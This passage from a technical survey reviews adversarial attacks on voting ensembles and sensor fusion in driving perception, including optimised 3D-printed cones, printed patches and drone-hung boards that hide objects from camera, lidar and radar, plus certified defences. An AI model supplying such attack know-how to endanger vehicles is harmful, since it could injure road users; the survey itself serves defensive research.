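| MNIST | 99.30 | 43.05 | 98.66 | 6.82 | 53.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.21 | 98.57 | 92.93 | under 0.01 | 99.99 |
| GTSRB | 99.38 | 20.17 | 96.99 | 1.35 | 48.26 |

The 98.57% for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks is far above the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues measured in 2016 for labels chosen by the attacker. Sharif and colleagues crafted each image on three networks together, used random transformations to improve transfer, and tested on networks of the same family. A majority vote among three ordinary networks with that average would have output the attacker's label on at least 97% of the images. On GTSRB, where the networks' designs varied more and there were 43 labels,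 targeted transfer was much weaker even without a defence.

#### Attackers without the weights

For the full system, Sharif and colleagues combined 5, 9 or 18 members and tried a range of agreement thresholds. Their attack targeted every wrong label, running 40 steps of PGD for each, and succeeded only if enough members agreed on the targeted label.

| Attacker | Images crafted on | Dataset and members | Unaltered images correct | Attack success |
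|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ordinary networks | CIFAR-10, 9 | 94.50% | 0.00% |
| Grey-box | A similar n-ML system with its own derangements | GTSRB, 9 | 98.30% | 1.56% |
| White-box | The real members | GTSRB, 18 | 86.01% to 93.19% | at most 8.20% |
| White-box | The real members | MNIST, 18 | 95.22% | 1.30% |

In the first case, an adversarially trained network classified 87.24% of unaltered images correctly and the attack succeeded on 14.02%, so n-ML looks better on both counts. But this comparison counts abstention as a success for the defender. The nine CIFAR-10 members gave their prescribed labels, which were all different, on 99.99% of adversarial images, so their votes must have disagreed on nearly every image. Someone with a few ordinary networks and no knowledge of the system could make it abstain on almost every image, while the adversarially trained network still gave the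 right label most of the time.

The grey-box attacker has to guess the derangements, which act as a secret key. Images crafted on a copy with different derangements split the real members' votes. Unlike an N-variant server, n-ML therefore loses some of its protection if a secret leaks. An attacker who obtains the members' weights does not need to know the derangements.

#### The white-box test

The white-box test was a joint attack on all the members and the threshold. On GTSRB, n-ML did clearly better than an adversarially trained network and two published detectors. Sharif and colleagues suggest that GTSRB's large number of labels explains this, because it allows more distinct derangements. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network let through more attacks than n-ML (3.70% against 1.30%) but classified more unaltered images correctly (99.25% against 95.22%). On CIFAR-10, too, neither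 defence was better on both measures.

These rates are lower bounds on what an attacker can achieve. Trying 42 wrong labels against 18 members for 40 steps takes about 30,000 gradients per GTSRB image, which is a serious effort, but 40 steps can be too few. The ordinary pair that Grefenstette and colleagues attacked looked fairly robust until they ran the attack for hundreds of steps. n-ML also relies on diversity much like that of the ensembles that failed against MORA. Its members aren't trained to classify altered images correctly, so it may be easy to find a perturbation that takes votes away from the correct label, even where it isn't easy to make the members agree on a wrong one.

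Sharif and colleagues ran a smaller test with L2 perturbations on MNIST. White-box attacks with a budget of 3 succeeded on 1.40% of images against an 18-member system, which classified 97.46% of unaltered images correctly.

High thresholds reduce accuracy less than they would if members' errors were independent. Five independent members with the average accuracy of n-ML's CIFAR-10 members would all be correct on only 69.31% of unaltered images. The actual five were all correct on 84.82%, because they tended to misclassify the same images. Running 18 members took 12 times as long as running one on CIFAR-10 and 16 times as long on GTSRB. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a system that abstains could take another picture or call a person, which is more practical for a door lock than for a moving car.

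### A traffic-sign vote under PGD

Gao and colleagues (2025) tested AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on two traffic-sign datasets, GTSRB and ArTS. The voting methods included hard and soft voting, with and without weights. The weights depended on how dangerous each network's mistakes were. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 counted ten times as much as a minor error, while confusing two kinds of warning sign did not count at all. EfficientNetB0 received a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126.

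The adversarial images came from FGSM and from ten steps of PGD. The table gives the GTSRB accuracies in percent.

| Test | Classifier or voter | Unaltered | PGD, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models | AlexNet | 94.28 | 46.90 | 41.62 |
| Single models | VGG16 | 97.34 | 56.77 | 51.29 |
| Single models | EfficientNetB0 | 98.16 | 55.47 | 51.12 |
| System | AlexNet, for comparison | 94.28 | 46.90 | 41.62 |
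| System | Majority vote | 97.89 | 61.74 | 61.69 |
| System | Weighted hard vote | 98.16 | 60.74 | 60.86 |
| System | Soft vote | 98.34 | 61.85 | 61.87 |
| System | Weighted soft vote | 98.35 | 62.20 | 62.17 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that voting makes the system much more robust than a single model. At ε = 0.03, the majority vote is nearly 15 points above AlexNet. They don't say which network they used to craft the images for the system test, so we can't tell whether the comparison is fair.

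#### Which network the attack targeted

EfficientNetB0 has more than half the weight in the weighted hard vote, so the vote always outputs EfficientNetB0's label. On unaltered images the two sets of results match exactly, including the number of dangerous errors. Under PGD they should also match if both tests used the same images, but the vote scored 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 scored 55.47%. EfficientNetB0 must therefore have been given different images in the two tests. AlexNet's results, however, are identical in both tests, including its 539 dangerous misreadings.

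The simplest explanation is that Gao and colleagues attacked each network directly in the first test, then gave all three the images crafted on AlexNet in the second. This is an inference, and they may instead have copied AlexNet's row from the first table as a baseline and attacked the system in some other way, although they describe no attack on the vote. The effect of the larger budget also fits an attack on AlexNet. When the budget rose from 0.03 to 0.05, AlexNet lost more than five points, while the majority vote lost only 0.05 points and the weighted vote gained slightly.

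The ArTS results fit less well. AlexNet again scored the same in both tests, 82.11% at ε = 0.03. The weighted vote again differs from EfficientNetB0, but here it scored lower, 91.69% against 92.14%, so EfficientNetB0 would have done worse on images crafted against AlexNet than on images crafted against itself. That can happen when the direct attack is weak. The published weights also come from GTSRB. On ArTS, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 had equal safety scores, so EfficientNetB0 may not have had more than half the weight there.

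#### What the figures say about the vote

If the inference is right, the 61.74% measures transfer from AlexNet. The attack targeted the baseline directly and affected the other two members only by transfer, which accounts for much of the 15-point gap. EfficientNetB0 would score 60.74% on the same images, the same as the weighted hard vote, so the majority vote would have gained one point over its best member.

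The single-model test already measures the weighted hard vote's accuracy under a white-box attack, because an attacker who knows the weights attacks EfficientNetB0. That leaves 55.47% accuracy at ε = 0.03 and 51.12% at ε = 0.05. The system test gives 60.74% and 60.86%, which overstates the vote's robust accuracy by more than 5 points at the smaller budget and more than 9 at the larger. VGG16 alone did slightly better under direct attack than the weighted vote did under the white-box attack, with 56.77% and 51.29%.

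The majority vote has no such shortcut, so a joint attack would have to fool two of the three members. Their wrong labels would have to match unless one of the two was AlexNet, whose label is used when all three members disagree. There were three pairs to try and the weights of all the members were available, so this attack would have taken little more computation than the single-model tests.

The direct attacks also look weak. AlexNet, which had no defence, still classified 46.90% of signs correctly after ten steps of PGD, and FGSM at ε = 0.03 lowered its accuracy by only 1.33 points. In tests by Grefenstette and colleagues on a different dataset, an ordinary network was still 9% accurate after 20 steps at a similar budget. On ArTS, EfficientNetB0's accuracy rose from 92.14% to 92.21% when the budget increased. A larger budget can't make a thorough attack weaker, so this attack is missing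 some adversarial perturbations. All these accuracies, for both single models and votes, are probably too high.

On the PGD images at ε = 0.03, the voters' accuracies differ by less than two points, but the majority vote made 338 dangerous misreadings, the weighted hard vote 62 and the weighted soft vote 48. Some of the majority vote's excess may come from its fallback, which hands split votes to AlexNet, the member with the most dangerous errors. However, an attacker could aim for dangerous misreadings instead of arbitrary ones.

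### The attackers compared

The results in the table aren't directly comparable. Sharif and colleagues count a forced abstention as a success for the defender, while the system by Gao and colleagues never abstains because it has a fallback. Zeng and colleagues report how often their detector distinguishes adversarial recordings from harmless ones. Of these tests, only n-ML's white-box test optimised an input against all the members and checked it against the voting rule.

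| Study | Members | Voter | Inputs crafted on | What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machida | Convolutional network, random forest, support vector machine | Majority | No attack | n/a | 98.07% of digits correct, best member 98.91% |
| Zeng and colleagues, real recordings | One target speech recogniser and several auxiliaries | Classifier trained on similarity scores | One recogniser | Its weights or its outputs | 99.88% detection accuracy |
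| Zeng and colleagues, simulated attacks | The same | The same | Nothing, as the scores are invented | Enough to fool some recognisers but not all | Training data for the detector |
| Sharif and colleagues, black-box | 9 n-ML members | Threshold | Ordinary networks | Nothing about the defence | 0.00% success on CIFAR-10 |
| Sharif and colleagues, grey-box | 9 n-ML members | Threshold | A copy with other derangements | The method, but no weights | 1.56% success on GTSRB |
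| Sharif and colleagues, white-box | 18 n-ML members | Threshold | All the members together | All weights and the threshold | At most 8.20% success on GTSRB |
| Gao and colleagues | AlexNet, VGG16, EfficientNetB0 | Majority, with AlexNet as fallback | Probably AlexNet alone | Probably one member's weights | 61.74% of GTSRB signs correct at ε = 0.03 |

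## Joint attacks on redundant sensors and detectors

Members that read the same camera receive the same pixel values, so an attacker has one input to alter. A camera and a lidar provide separate inputs, an image from the camera and a point cloud from the lidar. The lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and the point cloud lists the positions where those pulses hit something. A sticker changes the image but hardly moves the points. To fool both sensors at once, an attacker has to alter a physical object that both observe.

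Many designers treat fusion, the merging of several sensors' readings, as a defence because they assume no attack will reach every sensor. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

### One shape that two sensors miss

Cao and colleagues used the object's shape as the shared variable. They started from a digital mesh of a traffic cone, a surface of small flat faces that meet at points called vertices. Moving a vertex changes both where the laser pulses land and how the cone looks in a photograph. The attacker moves the vertices until neither detector reports the cone, then 3D-prints the altered cone and leaves it in the road for the car to hit.

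Each round of the optimisation works as follows:

1. Shift and rotate the mesh at random, so that the final shape works from more than one position.
2. Simulate laser pulses hitting the mesh and add the resulting points to a real point cloud of the road.
3. Draw the same mesh into a real photograph of the road, using the measured positions of the two sensors so that both views agree.
4. Run both detectors and add up their confidence that an object is there.
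5. Move the vertices to lower the total, keeping every coordinate within ε of its original value.

The attacker therefore minimises

average over t of [c_L(t(S′)) + c_C(t(S′))] + λ · R(S′)

where S′ is the altered mesh, t is a random shift and rotation, and c_L and c_C are the confidences of the lidar and camera detectors. R penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look suspicious, and λ sets its weight.

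The gradient has to pass from the detectors back to the vertices, but many lidar detectors block it. They divide space into cells and work from quantities such as the number of points in each. That number stays constant while a point moves within its cell and jumps when the point leaves, so, like a count of votes, it gives no useful gradient. One remedy shares each point among the eight nearest cells according to distance. If cells are one unit wide and a point lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 units from its cell's centre along the three axes, the cell receives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 of a point, although the whole point is inside. Cao and colleagues replaced the plain distances with a steep S-shaped curve, which brings the share close to 1 and still has a gradient.

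#### Results in simulation

The attack targets detectors from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that merge the detectors' outputs with hand-written rules. It ignores these rules because they have no useful gradient. An attempt counts as a success only if both detectors miss the object, because no rule can then restore it. The same condition applies under the affirmative rule for merging boxes, where an attacker has to fool every detector to hide an object.

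Cao and colleagues attacked four pairs of detectors, each combining one of two lidar detectors with one of two camera detectors. They inserted the objects into 100 scenes from KITTI, a collection of real driving data, placing them 7 metres from the car, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h. All four pairs detected the unaltered objects in every scene.

| Object | How they altered it | Limit ε | Missed by both detectors |
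|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | Joint attack | 2 cm | 100% |
| Bench | Joint attack | 2 cm | 100% |
| Toy car | Joint attack | 2 cm | 91% to 97% |
| Traffic cone | Joint attack | 1 cm | 93% |
| Traffic cone | Joint attack | 0.5 cm | 76% |
| Traffic cone | Genetic algorithm, no gradients | 2 cm | 9% |
| Traffic cone | Random changes of similar average size | none | 8% |

The attack moved the cone's vertices nearly as far as the limit allowed. Each coordinate could change by at most 2 cm, so a vertex could move at most 2√3 ≈ 3.46 cm, and the vertices moved 3.28 cm on average against the newest pair. The success rates don't measure how much harder the second sensor made the attack, because that would require knowing the smallest change that fools each sensor alone.

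Toy cars made to fool one pair of detectors also fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time. Each pair shares one detector with two of the other three, so the toy cars would probably fool an unrelated system less often.

#### Results with printed objects

The test on a real vehicle covered only the lidar. Cao and colleagues drove around a printed 75 cm cube, and an older Apollo detector found it in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube of the same size.

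They tested both sensors together only in miniature, with a cone at 1:6.67 scale on a paper road, a phone camera and a small lidar. The detectors found the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and the altered one at 2. With so few positions, the result is consistent with a true success rate for the attack of about 68% to 99%. All the positions corresponded to a cone 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, so the test provides little evidence about detection as the car approaches from further away.

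### A camera-only attack on learned fusion

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, left the lidar data untouched and attacked six camera-lidar models with printed patterns. These models have no separate detectors whose answers a rule could compare. Most of them extract numerical features from the image and the point cloud and mix the two sets in later layers. In a simplified layer with image features a₁ and a₂ and lidar features b₁ and b₂, one mixed feature is

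c = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + v₁b₁ + v₂b₂

If the patch changes a₁ by Δ, then c changes by w₁Δ even though every lidar reading is correct. The camera's influence depends on the learned weights and on how large the attacker can make Δ, whereas in a hard vote the camera could change only its own vote. An attacker who has those weights can backpropagate through the whole network to the patch, as in an ordinary white-box attack on a single model.

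A patch one metre square on the back of a car lowered the car's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 across the six models, which discard detections scoring below 0.3. Other objects were unaffected. A larger patch on the road hid nearby objects from only two of the models. It cut mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.824 to 0.353 in one and from 0.886 to 0.553 in the other. Both models process images with a transformer. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one of them with a convolutional network instead, its vulnerable regions shrank towards the objects.

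The attack works even where the camera contributes very little. One model, DeepInteraction, has a published score of 0.692 with lidar alone and 0.699 with both sensors. Adding the camera raised the published score by only 0.007, but a printed sheet could then lower a car's score from 0.658 to 0.110. A flat sheet on the back of a car should barely affect the lidar-only version, so the camera made the model more vulnerable to this attack.

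### What the two attacks imply for a vote

A system that runs separate camera and lidar detectors and merges their outputs is much closer to a vote. Cheng and colleagues did not test such a system, but they expect a camera attack to affect only its camera detector, with the outcome depending on how much weight each sensor has. The first four rows below follow from the rules, assuming that the lidar detector still detects a car with a patch on it. The last row gives test results.

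| Fusion | Patch that fools the camera detector | Object that fools both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Report a car if either detector does | Car detected | Car missed |
| Report a car only if both do | Car missed | Car missed |
| Follow the lidar in a disagreement | Car detected | Car missed |
| Follow the camera in a disagreement | Car missed | Car missed |
| Learned fusion | Average score below the threshold on all six models | Car missed more than half the time |

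In *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) optimised both the shape and the texture of one object on a car's roof. They attacked a learned-fusion model and a cascaded model, which uses the sensors separately. On KITTI, each model failed to detect the car more than half the time, and the image contributed more to the attack's success than the point cloud did.

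The camera-only result is strong evidence against learned fusion but weak evidence against voting. Cao's result applies to any rule for merging the outputs of the attacked detectors, including the rule most favourable to the defender. A vote with more sensors could still detect that object if the extra members detect it.

As with merged boxes, accepting an object when either detector reports it makes a car hardest to hide but a phantom obstacle easiest to create. If both detectors have to agree, an attacker must coordinate two attacks to create a phantom. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) simulated such a coordinated attack by combining an infrared laser with false lidar signals.

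If a system gives one sensor priority, an attacker can concentrate on it, as on a heavily weighted voting member. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes the frustum attack, which targets only lidar but compromised eight perception algorithms, including some that also used a camera. An image gives an object's direction but not its exact distance, so false lidar points along the line of sight to a real car can still match the car's bounding box in the camera image. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the attack worked on Apollo because Apollo gives lidar results more weight. They add that a system could detect a disagreement between its two sensors but could not determine which to trust. Two-version software can likewise detect a disagreement without determining which version to trust.

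### A printed patch against several detectors

Several detectors on one camera share the same pixels, but a printed patch has to fool them from many viewpoints without further adjustment. The attacker can optimise the patch on a sum of the detectors' scores, reweighted if necessary, as in other joint attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, with a patch optimised on two detectors together. In digital tests, the patch substantially degraded other detectors, including on datasets not used in the optimisation. The paper also reports that success rates stayed high when patches were printed, photographed and placed in real scenes.

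This would be a joint attack on a system that used the two source detectors as its members, and a transfer attack, with those detectors as surrogates, on a system built from other detectors. Success rates for separate detectors, like transfer rates, don't give the failure rate of a vote, because that depends on how often the detectors miss the same object in the same frame.

The idea has also been applied outside road scenes. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues trained patterns on single detectors and on ensembles, then tested them on posters and clothing. *DOEPatch* (2023) adjusted the weight given to each detector during optimisation and also used printed clothing to interfere with person detection.

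### Distance, angle and lighting

A digital perturbation reaches the classifier exactly as the attacker computed it, but a printed patch shrinks in the image as the car moves away. Cheng and colleagues measured this effect in a driving simulator, with patches on the back of a car and DeepInteraction as the target. The table shows the car's detection score. The model misses the car when the score falls below 0.3.

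| Distance | No patch | 1 m × 1 m patch | 0.5 m × 0.5 m patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.711 | 0.074 | 0.146 |
| 8 m | 0.682 | 0.105 | 0.191 |
| 10 m | 0.643 | 0.127 | 0.402 |
| 15 m | 0.655 | 0.146 | 0.626 |

The patch's size in the image seems to explain most of this. A half-metre patch at 8 metres looks about as wide as a one-metre patch at 16 metres, and their scores are similar (0.191 and 0.146). The half-metre patch stops working by 10 metres, so a one-metre patch would probably stop working by about 20. Cao and colleagues give braking distances of up to 35 metres for speeds near 90 km/h. At that speed, a car would probably detect a patched vehicle in time to start braking, but a car moving slowly in traffic might not.

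The road patch has a shorter range. A 3-by-5-metre version cut one model's mean average precision by 59% at 9 metres, 9% at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10 metres. With the patch rotated by up to 15 degrees either way, the reduction was between 48% and 70%. In simulated light from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., a smaller road patch reduced accuracy by 53% to 66%.

Cheng and colleagues also printed the smaller road patch and photographed it with three pedestrians nearby. They put the photographs into 30 frames of an existing dataset and kept that dataset's lidar readings. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217, and a repeat at 9 in the morning gave 0.253. This shows that the pattern still works when printed and photographed with a real camera, but no lidar scanned the actual scene.

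A shape can work over a longer range than a patch. Cao's cone evaded both detectors at 95.5% to 96.6% of sampled positions between 5 and 35 metres when it was optimised with random shifts and rotations, compared with about 80% without them.

### Many frames and tracking

A car receives many frames as it approaches an object, and *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that fooling a single one may have little effect. A tracker links detections over time. It typically keeps an object for a short while after the detector loses it, which helps the defender. It also typically requires several detections before accepting a new object, which can help the attacker.

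Suppose a tracker runs at ten frames a second and accepts an object after detections in three of five successive frames. If an attack hides a cone in 96% of frames, independently, a given group of five frames has only a 0.06% chance of containing at least three detections. The tracker would probably discard the few correct detections as noise. If the attack hides the cone in 70% of frames, the chance is 16% per group, and over three seconds the tracker has at least a two-in-three chance of accepting the cone. Real misses depend on position and tend to come in runs, so these figures are only a rough guide.

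An object that the car has already detected is harder to hide. At 30 km/h, the same tracker would keep a pedestrian for about 4 more metres of travel after the detector lost them. The road patch works only within about 9 metres, so an approaching car would normally have detected the pedestrian and begun to brake before coming within that range. A car waiting at a junction with the patch on the road a few metres ahead would not be protected in this way, because the tracker would drop the pedestrian after half a second.

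Cao and colleagues ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator at 30 km/h. The simulated vehicle hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone every time. Both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker had nothing to follow. The experiment shows that tracking can't compensate for a persistent miss, but not whether it can compensate for brief ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that their patch would also disrupt tracking because it affects every frame, but they did not measure this.

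### Three sensors and a real vehicle

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest real-vehicle evidence for a joint attack on a camera, a lidar and a radar. They used a piece of cardboard with a coloured patch and a sheet of metal foil. The colours mislead the camera's detector, and the board's laser reflections alter the lidar's point cloud. The foil acts as a tilted mirror that sends radar waves away from the receiver. It doesn't need to cover the whole vehicle, because the radar discards any echo below its noise threshold.

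The attacker computes the number, size, colours and positions of the boards in advance and can then hang them from drones near the target vehicle. Zhu and colleagues report that two small boards continuously hid a vehicle from the perception system of a real test car. Cao and colleagues had suggested that adding radar might make their attack harder, but a third type of sensor did not prevent Zhu and colleagues' joint attack. However, the attacker had full knowledge of the fusion system and could choose the road, the weather and the target vehicle.

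Evidence of this kind is still scarce. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and classified only six as attacks on the fusion stage. Most of the 48 used datasets or simulators, and many recommended fusion as a defence without testing it against an attacker who knows about it. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion algorithms against eight camera attacks and three radar attacks, also in simulation on recorded data. It recommended training the algorithms on attacked inputs.

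Existing defences reduced the success of Cao's attack but did not stop it. Smoothing the sensor data lowered the cone's success rate from 100% to 66%, and retraining the camera detector on adversarial benches lowered the bench's success rate to 69%. The attacker had not adapted to the smoothing, so an adapted attack would probably succeed more than 66% of the time.

A different approach is to check for physical effects that a hidden object can't easily avoid. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) looks for lidar shadows, the empty regions behind objects that block the laser. Cao's cone would cast one even when both detectors miss it. Such a check adds a member that works on a different principle, and measuring its value would require a joint attack on the shadow check and the detectors.

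## Guarantees for voting classifiers

Any robust accuracy measured with an attack could drop if someone found a better attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof, for one image and one perturbation budget, that no permitted perturbation changes the system's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. An image without a certificate may still be safe, because the certifier may have failed to find a proof.

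### Certifying one member at a time

If more than half of the members have certificates for the correct label on an image, the majority vote on that image is safe, because the attacker can't change enough votes to alter the result. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for committees of language models, and the same argument works for image classifiers.

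Many certifiers also report the largest budget for which their proof holds. If A, B and C all read a stop sign correctly, with certificates up to L2 lengths of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, the majority vote has a certificate up to 0.7, because the certificates of B and C both hold up to that length. C alone has a larger certificate on this image, so the vote helps only if different members have the larger certificates on different images. If each member has a certificate for 70% of images, the share of images for which at least two members have one can be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

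Under unanimity, one certified member rules out a wrong output, although the attacker can still force an abstention by fooling another member. The rule doesn't work for a soft vote that adds logits, because certifying the labels of B and C doesn't limit A's logits, which could outweigh theirs.

Other ways of combining certified members can produce false guarantees. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied cascades in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*. A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and outputs the label of the first one that has a certificate. Suppose A misreads a stop sign as "speed limit 80" without a certificate, and B reads "stop" with one. The cascade outputs "stop" and treats B's certificate as its own. But an attacker may be able to alter the image slightly so that A gains a certificate for "speed limit 80", which the cascade then outputs. In one test,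 such attacks cut a cascade's accuracy to 11%, although it had supposedly certified correct outputs for 97% of the images. Mangal and colleagues propose weighted voting instead and prove that its certificates are valid whenever the members' certificates are.

### Certifying the members together

Certifying each member separately can miss images on which the ensemble is safe. If one perturbation fools classifier A and another fools classifier B, but none fools both, then neither classifier can be certified. Yet a vote that requires both to agree can never output a wrong label.

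Jonas and Evans certify an ensemble by joining its members into one large network whose last layer averages their scores. They then apply a certifier designed for single networks, which computes a region containing every output the attacker could cause and checks that the correct label has the highest score throughout it. The region is made larger than necessary to keep the computation manageable, so some safe images fail the check.

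A certificate for the average score also rules out a unanimous vote for the wrong class. If "stop" has a higher average score than "speed limit 80" under every permitted perturbation, at least one member must always score "stop" higher. That member can be A for one perturbation and B for another, so certifying each member separately misses these cases.

Jonas and Evans tested this on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and small five-layer networks. They trained each member to be robust on only some of the digits. The table gives percentages of the test digits.

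| Members | Digits each member protects | Certified, unanimous vote | Certified, averaged scores | Unaltered digits rejected by unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 72.7 | 72.7 | n/a |
| 2 | Five | 77.3 | 78.1 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Two | 84.1 | 85.3 | 8.1 |
| 10 | One | 85.4 | 85.6 | 9.7 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from specialisation. The member that protected the digit 3 had certificates for 84.2% of the 3s but only 8.5% of all digits. The unanimity figures appear to come from certifying members one at a time, in which case joint certification added at most 1.2 percentage points. Only one member protects each digit, so the ten-member system is less redundant than its size suggests.

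For a majority vote of five members, separate certification covered almost no digits. This is expected, since the rule needs three certified members and only one was trained to protect any given digit. Coverage might be much higher if all five members protected every digit.

The certificate for the average doesn't cover a hard majority vote of three or more, because two members could narrowly prefer a wrong label while the third favors the correct one strongly enough to keep the average correct. The method extends to that case, though Jonas and Evans did not try it. If the average of each pair in a three-member ensemble has a certificate, no two members can agree on a wrong label, so a strict majority vote can never output one. This approach needs a certificate for every smallest possible majority, which means three certificates for three members, 10 for five and 126 for nine.

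*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) had already certified soft votes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Choosing the members' weights to increase the provable margin of the correct label worked better than weighting them equally. Scale was the main obstacle to these methods. Jonas and Evans also tried an exact certifier, but it was too slow for networks with convolutional layers, and they concluded that neither of their certifiers could yet handle more than tiny models.

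### Smoothed ensembles

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it needs only their output labels. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a noisy copy gets this label with probability p, where p is above ½, no perturbation with an L2 length below

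R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the output. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell-curve value stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius R is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, often 99.9%.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single network with an ensemble. Each noisy copy goes through every member, and the average of their logits determines the label. Noise makes the correct label's lead fluctuate, and averaging reduces the fluctuation. If k similar members have fluctuations with correlation ζ, the variance falls to (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k of its value for one member.

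The certified radius therefore grows by a factor of √(k/(1 + (k − 1)ζ)) if the lead follows a bell curve and only one wrong label matters. This is the same formula as for the extra perturbation needed to fool k members in the linear model. Here too, extra members soon stop adding much, and three to five gave most of the benefit in the experiments.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5. It compares one ResNet-110 with ten, trained in three ways: on noisy images, with an added loss that rewards consistent predictions under noise, or on adversarial examples with noise.

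| Training | Radius 0.5, one | Radius 0.5, ten | Radius 1.0, one | Radius 1.0, ten | Radius 1.75, one | Radius 1.75, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 42.2 | 49.8 | 22.0 | 29.8 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Consistency | 48.8 | 49.4 | 36.0 | 38.6 | 16.4 | 19.8 |
| Adversarial | 46.0 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 25.0 |

The ensemble helped most when the members' training was weakest. The results at radius 1.75 also give a certificate for the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, because a CIFAR-10 perturbation within that budget has an L2 length of at most 1.74. No attack within the budget can reduce accuracy on these images below 25.0% for the ten adversarially trained networks or 23.4% for the single network, a difference of eight images. The best hard vote that Devvrit and colleagues tested scored 59.84% under attack at about the same budget, but without a guarantee.

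#### Training members for the certificate

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out when a soft vote is safe. Let mᵢ be the correct label's lead over a wrong label in member i, gᵢ the gradient of that lead and wᵢ the member's weight. The wrong label can't win within radius r if

r · ‖Σ wᵢgᵢ‖ ≤ Σ wᵢmᵢ − βr² Σ wᵢ

where β limits how quickly the members' gradients can change as the image changes. For linear members, β is 0 and the condition is exact. As in the linear model, diverse gradients make the vote safe at larger radii, and so do large leads.

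Yang and colleagues trained ensemble members for both properties and certified the resulting ensemble by smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5, certified accuracy was 21.9% for a single network, 24.2% for an ordinary average of three networks and 30.3% for three trained this way. Earlier diversity training seemed effective until stronger attacks appeared, but a certified gain holds against every attack within the budget. However, a single adversarially trained network reached 28.0% at the same radius in the study by Horváth and colleagues, so the benefit of diversity depends heavily on the baseline.

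#### Hard votes and mixed members

Smoothing can also certify a hard vote. For an ensemble of ten members trained on noisy images, Horváth and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 53.2% with a hard vote and 55.4% with a soft vote, at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5. The certificate applies to the most common result across noisy copies of the image, so a car that runs its three members once on the original image gets no guarantee.

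An ensemble whose members are trained in different ways is closer to an N-version system. In tests by Horváth and colleagues, combining such members increased the average certified radius by up to 5% over the best member, and *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also reports gains from mixed ensembles. But combining members of uneven quality can make the result worse. Three adversarially trained ImageNet networks together classified 38.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 40.6% for the best one alone.

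More recent work changes the voters or how their votes are combined. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) adds noise to the network's weights as well as the image, so each vote comes from a slightly different network. *CEAR* (2026) compares ways of combining members and finds that a geometric median, which limits the influence of outliers, suits small radii and that giving stronger members more weight suits large ones.

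#### Running costs

In their main experiments, Horváth and colleagues certified each image by running 100,000 noisy copies of it through every member of the ensemble. On one graphics card, certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took 4.12 hours with a single ResNet-110 (about 30 seconds per image) and 41.2 hours with ten (about five minutes per image). With three ResNet-50s on two cards, each ImageNet image took about three minutes.

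Using more noisy copies with a single network is a poor substitute for adding members. In one example, going from one member to 50 increased the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many noisy copies with one member increased it by 28%.

If the designer needs a certificate for only one fixed radius, the system can stop sampling once the result is clear. It can also skip the last five members when the first five agree. These shortcuts made the ten-member system 67 times faster at a radius of 0.25 and 12 times faster at 1.5, without lowering certified accuracy. Each image still took about 4 seconds at the smaller radius and 24 seconds at the larger. Newer hardware is faster, but a car that processes ten frames a second has only a tenth of a second for each. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reduces the computation by replacing the separate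 members with one network that has several output heads.

### Votes over parts of the image

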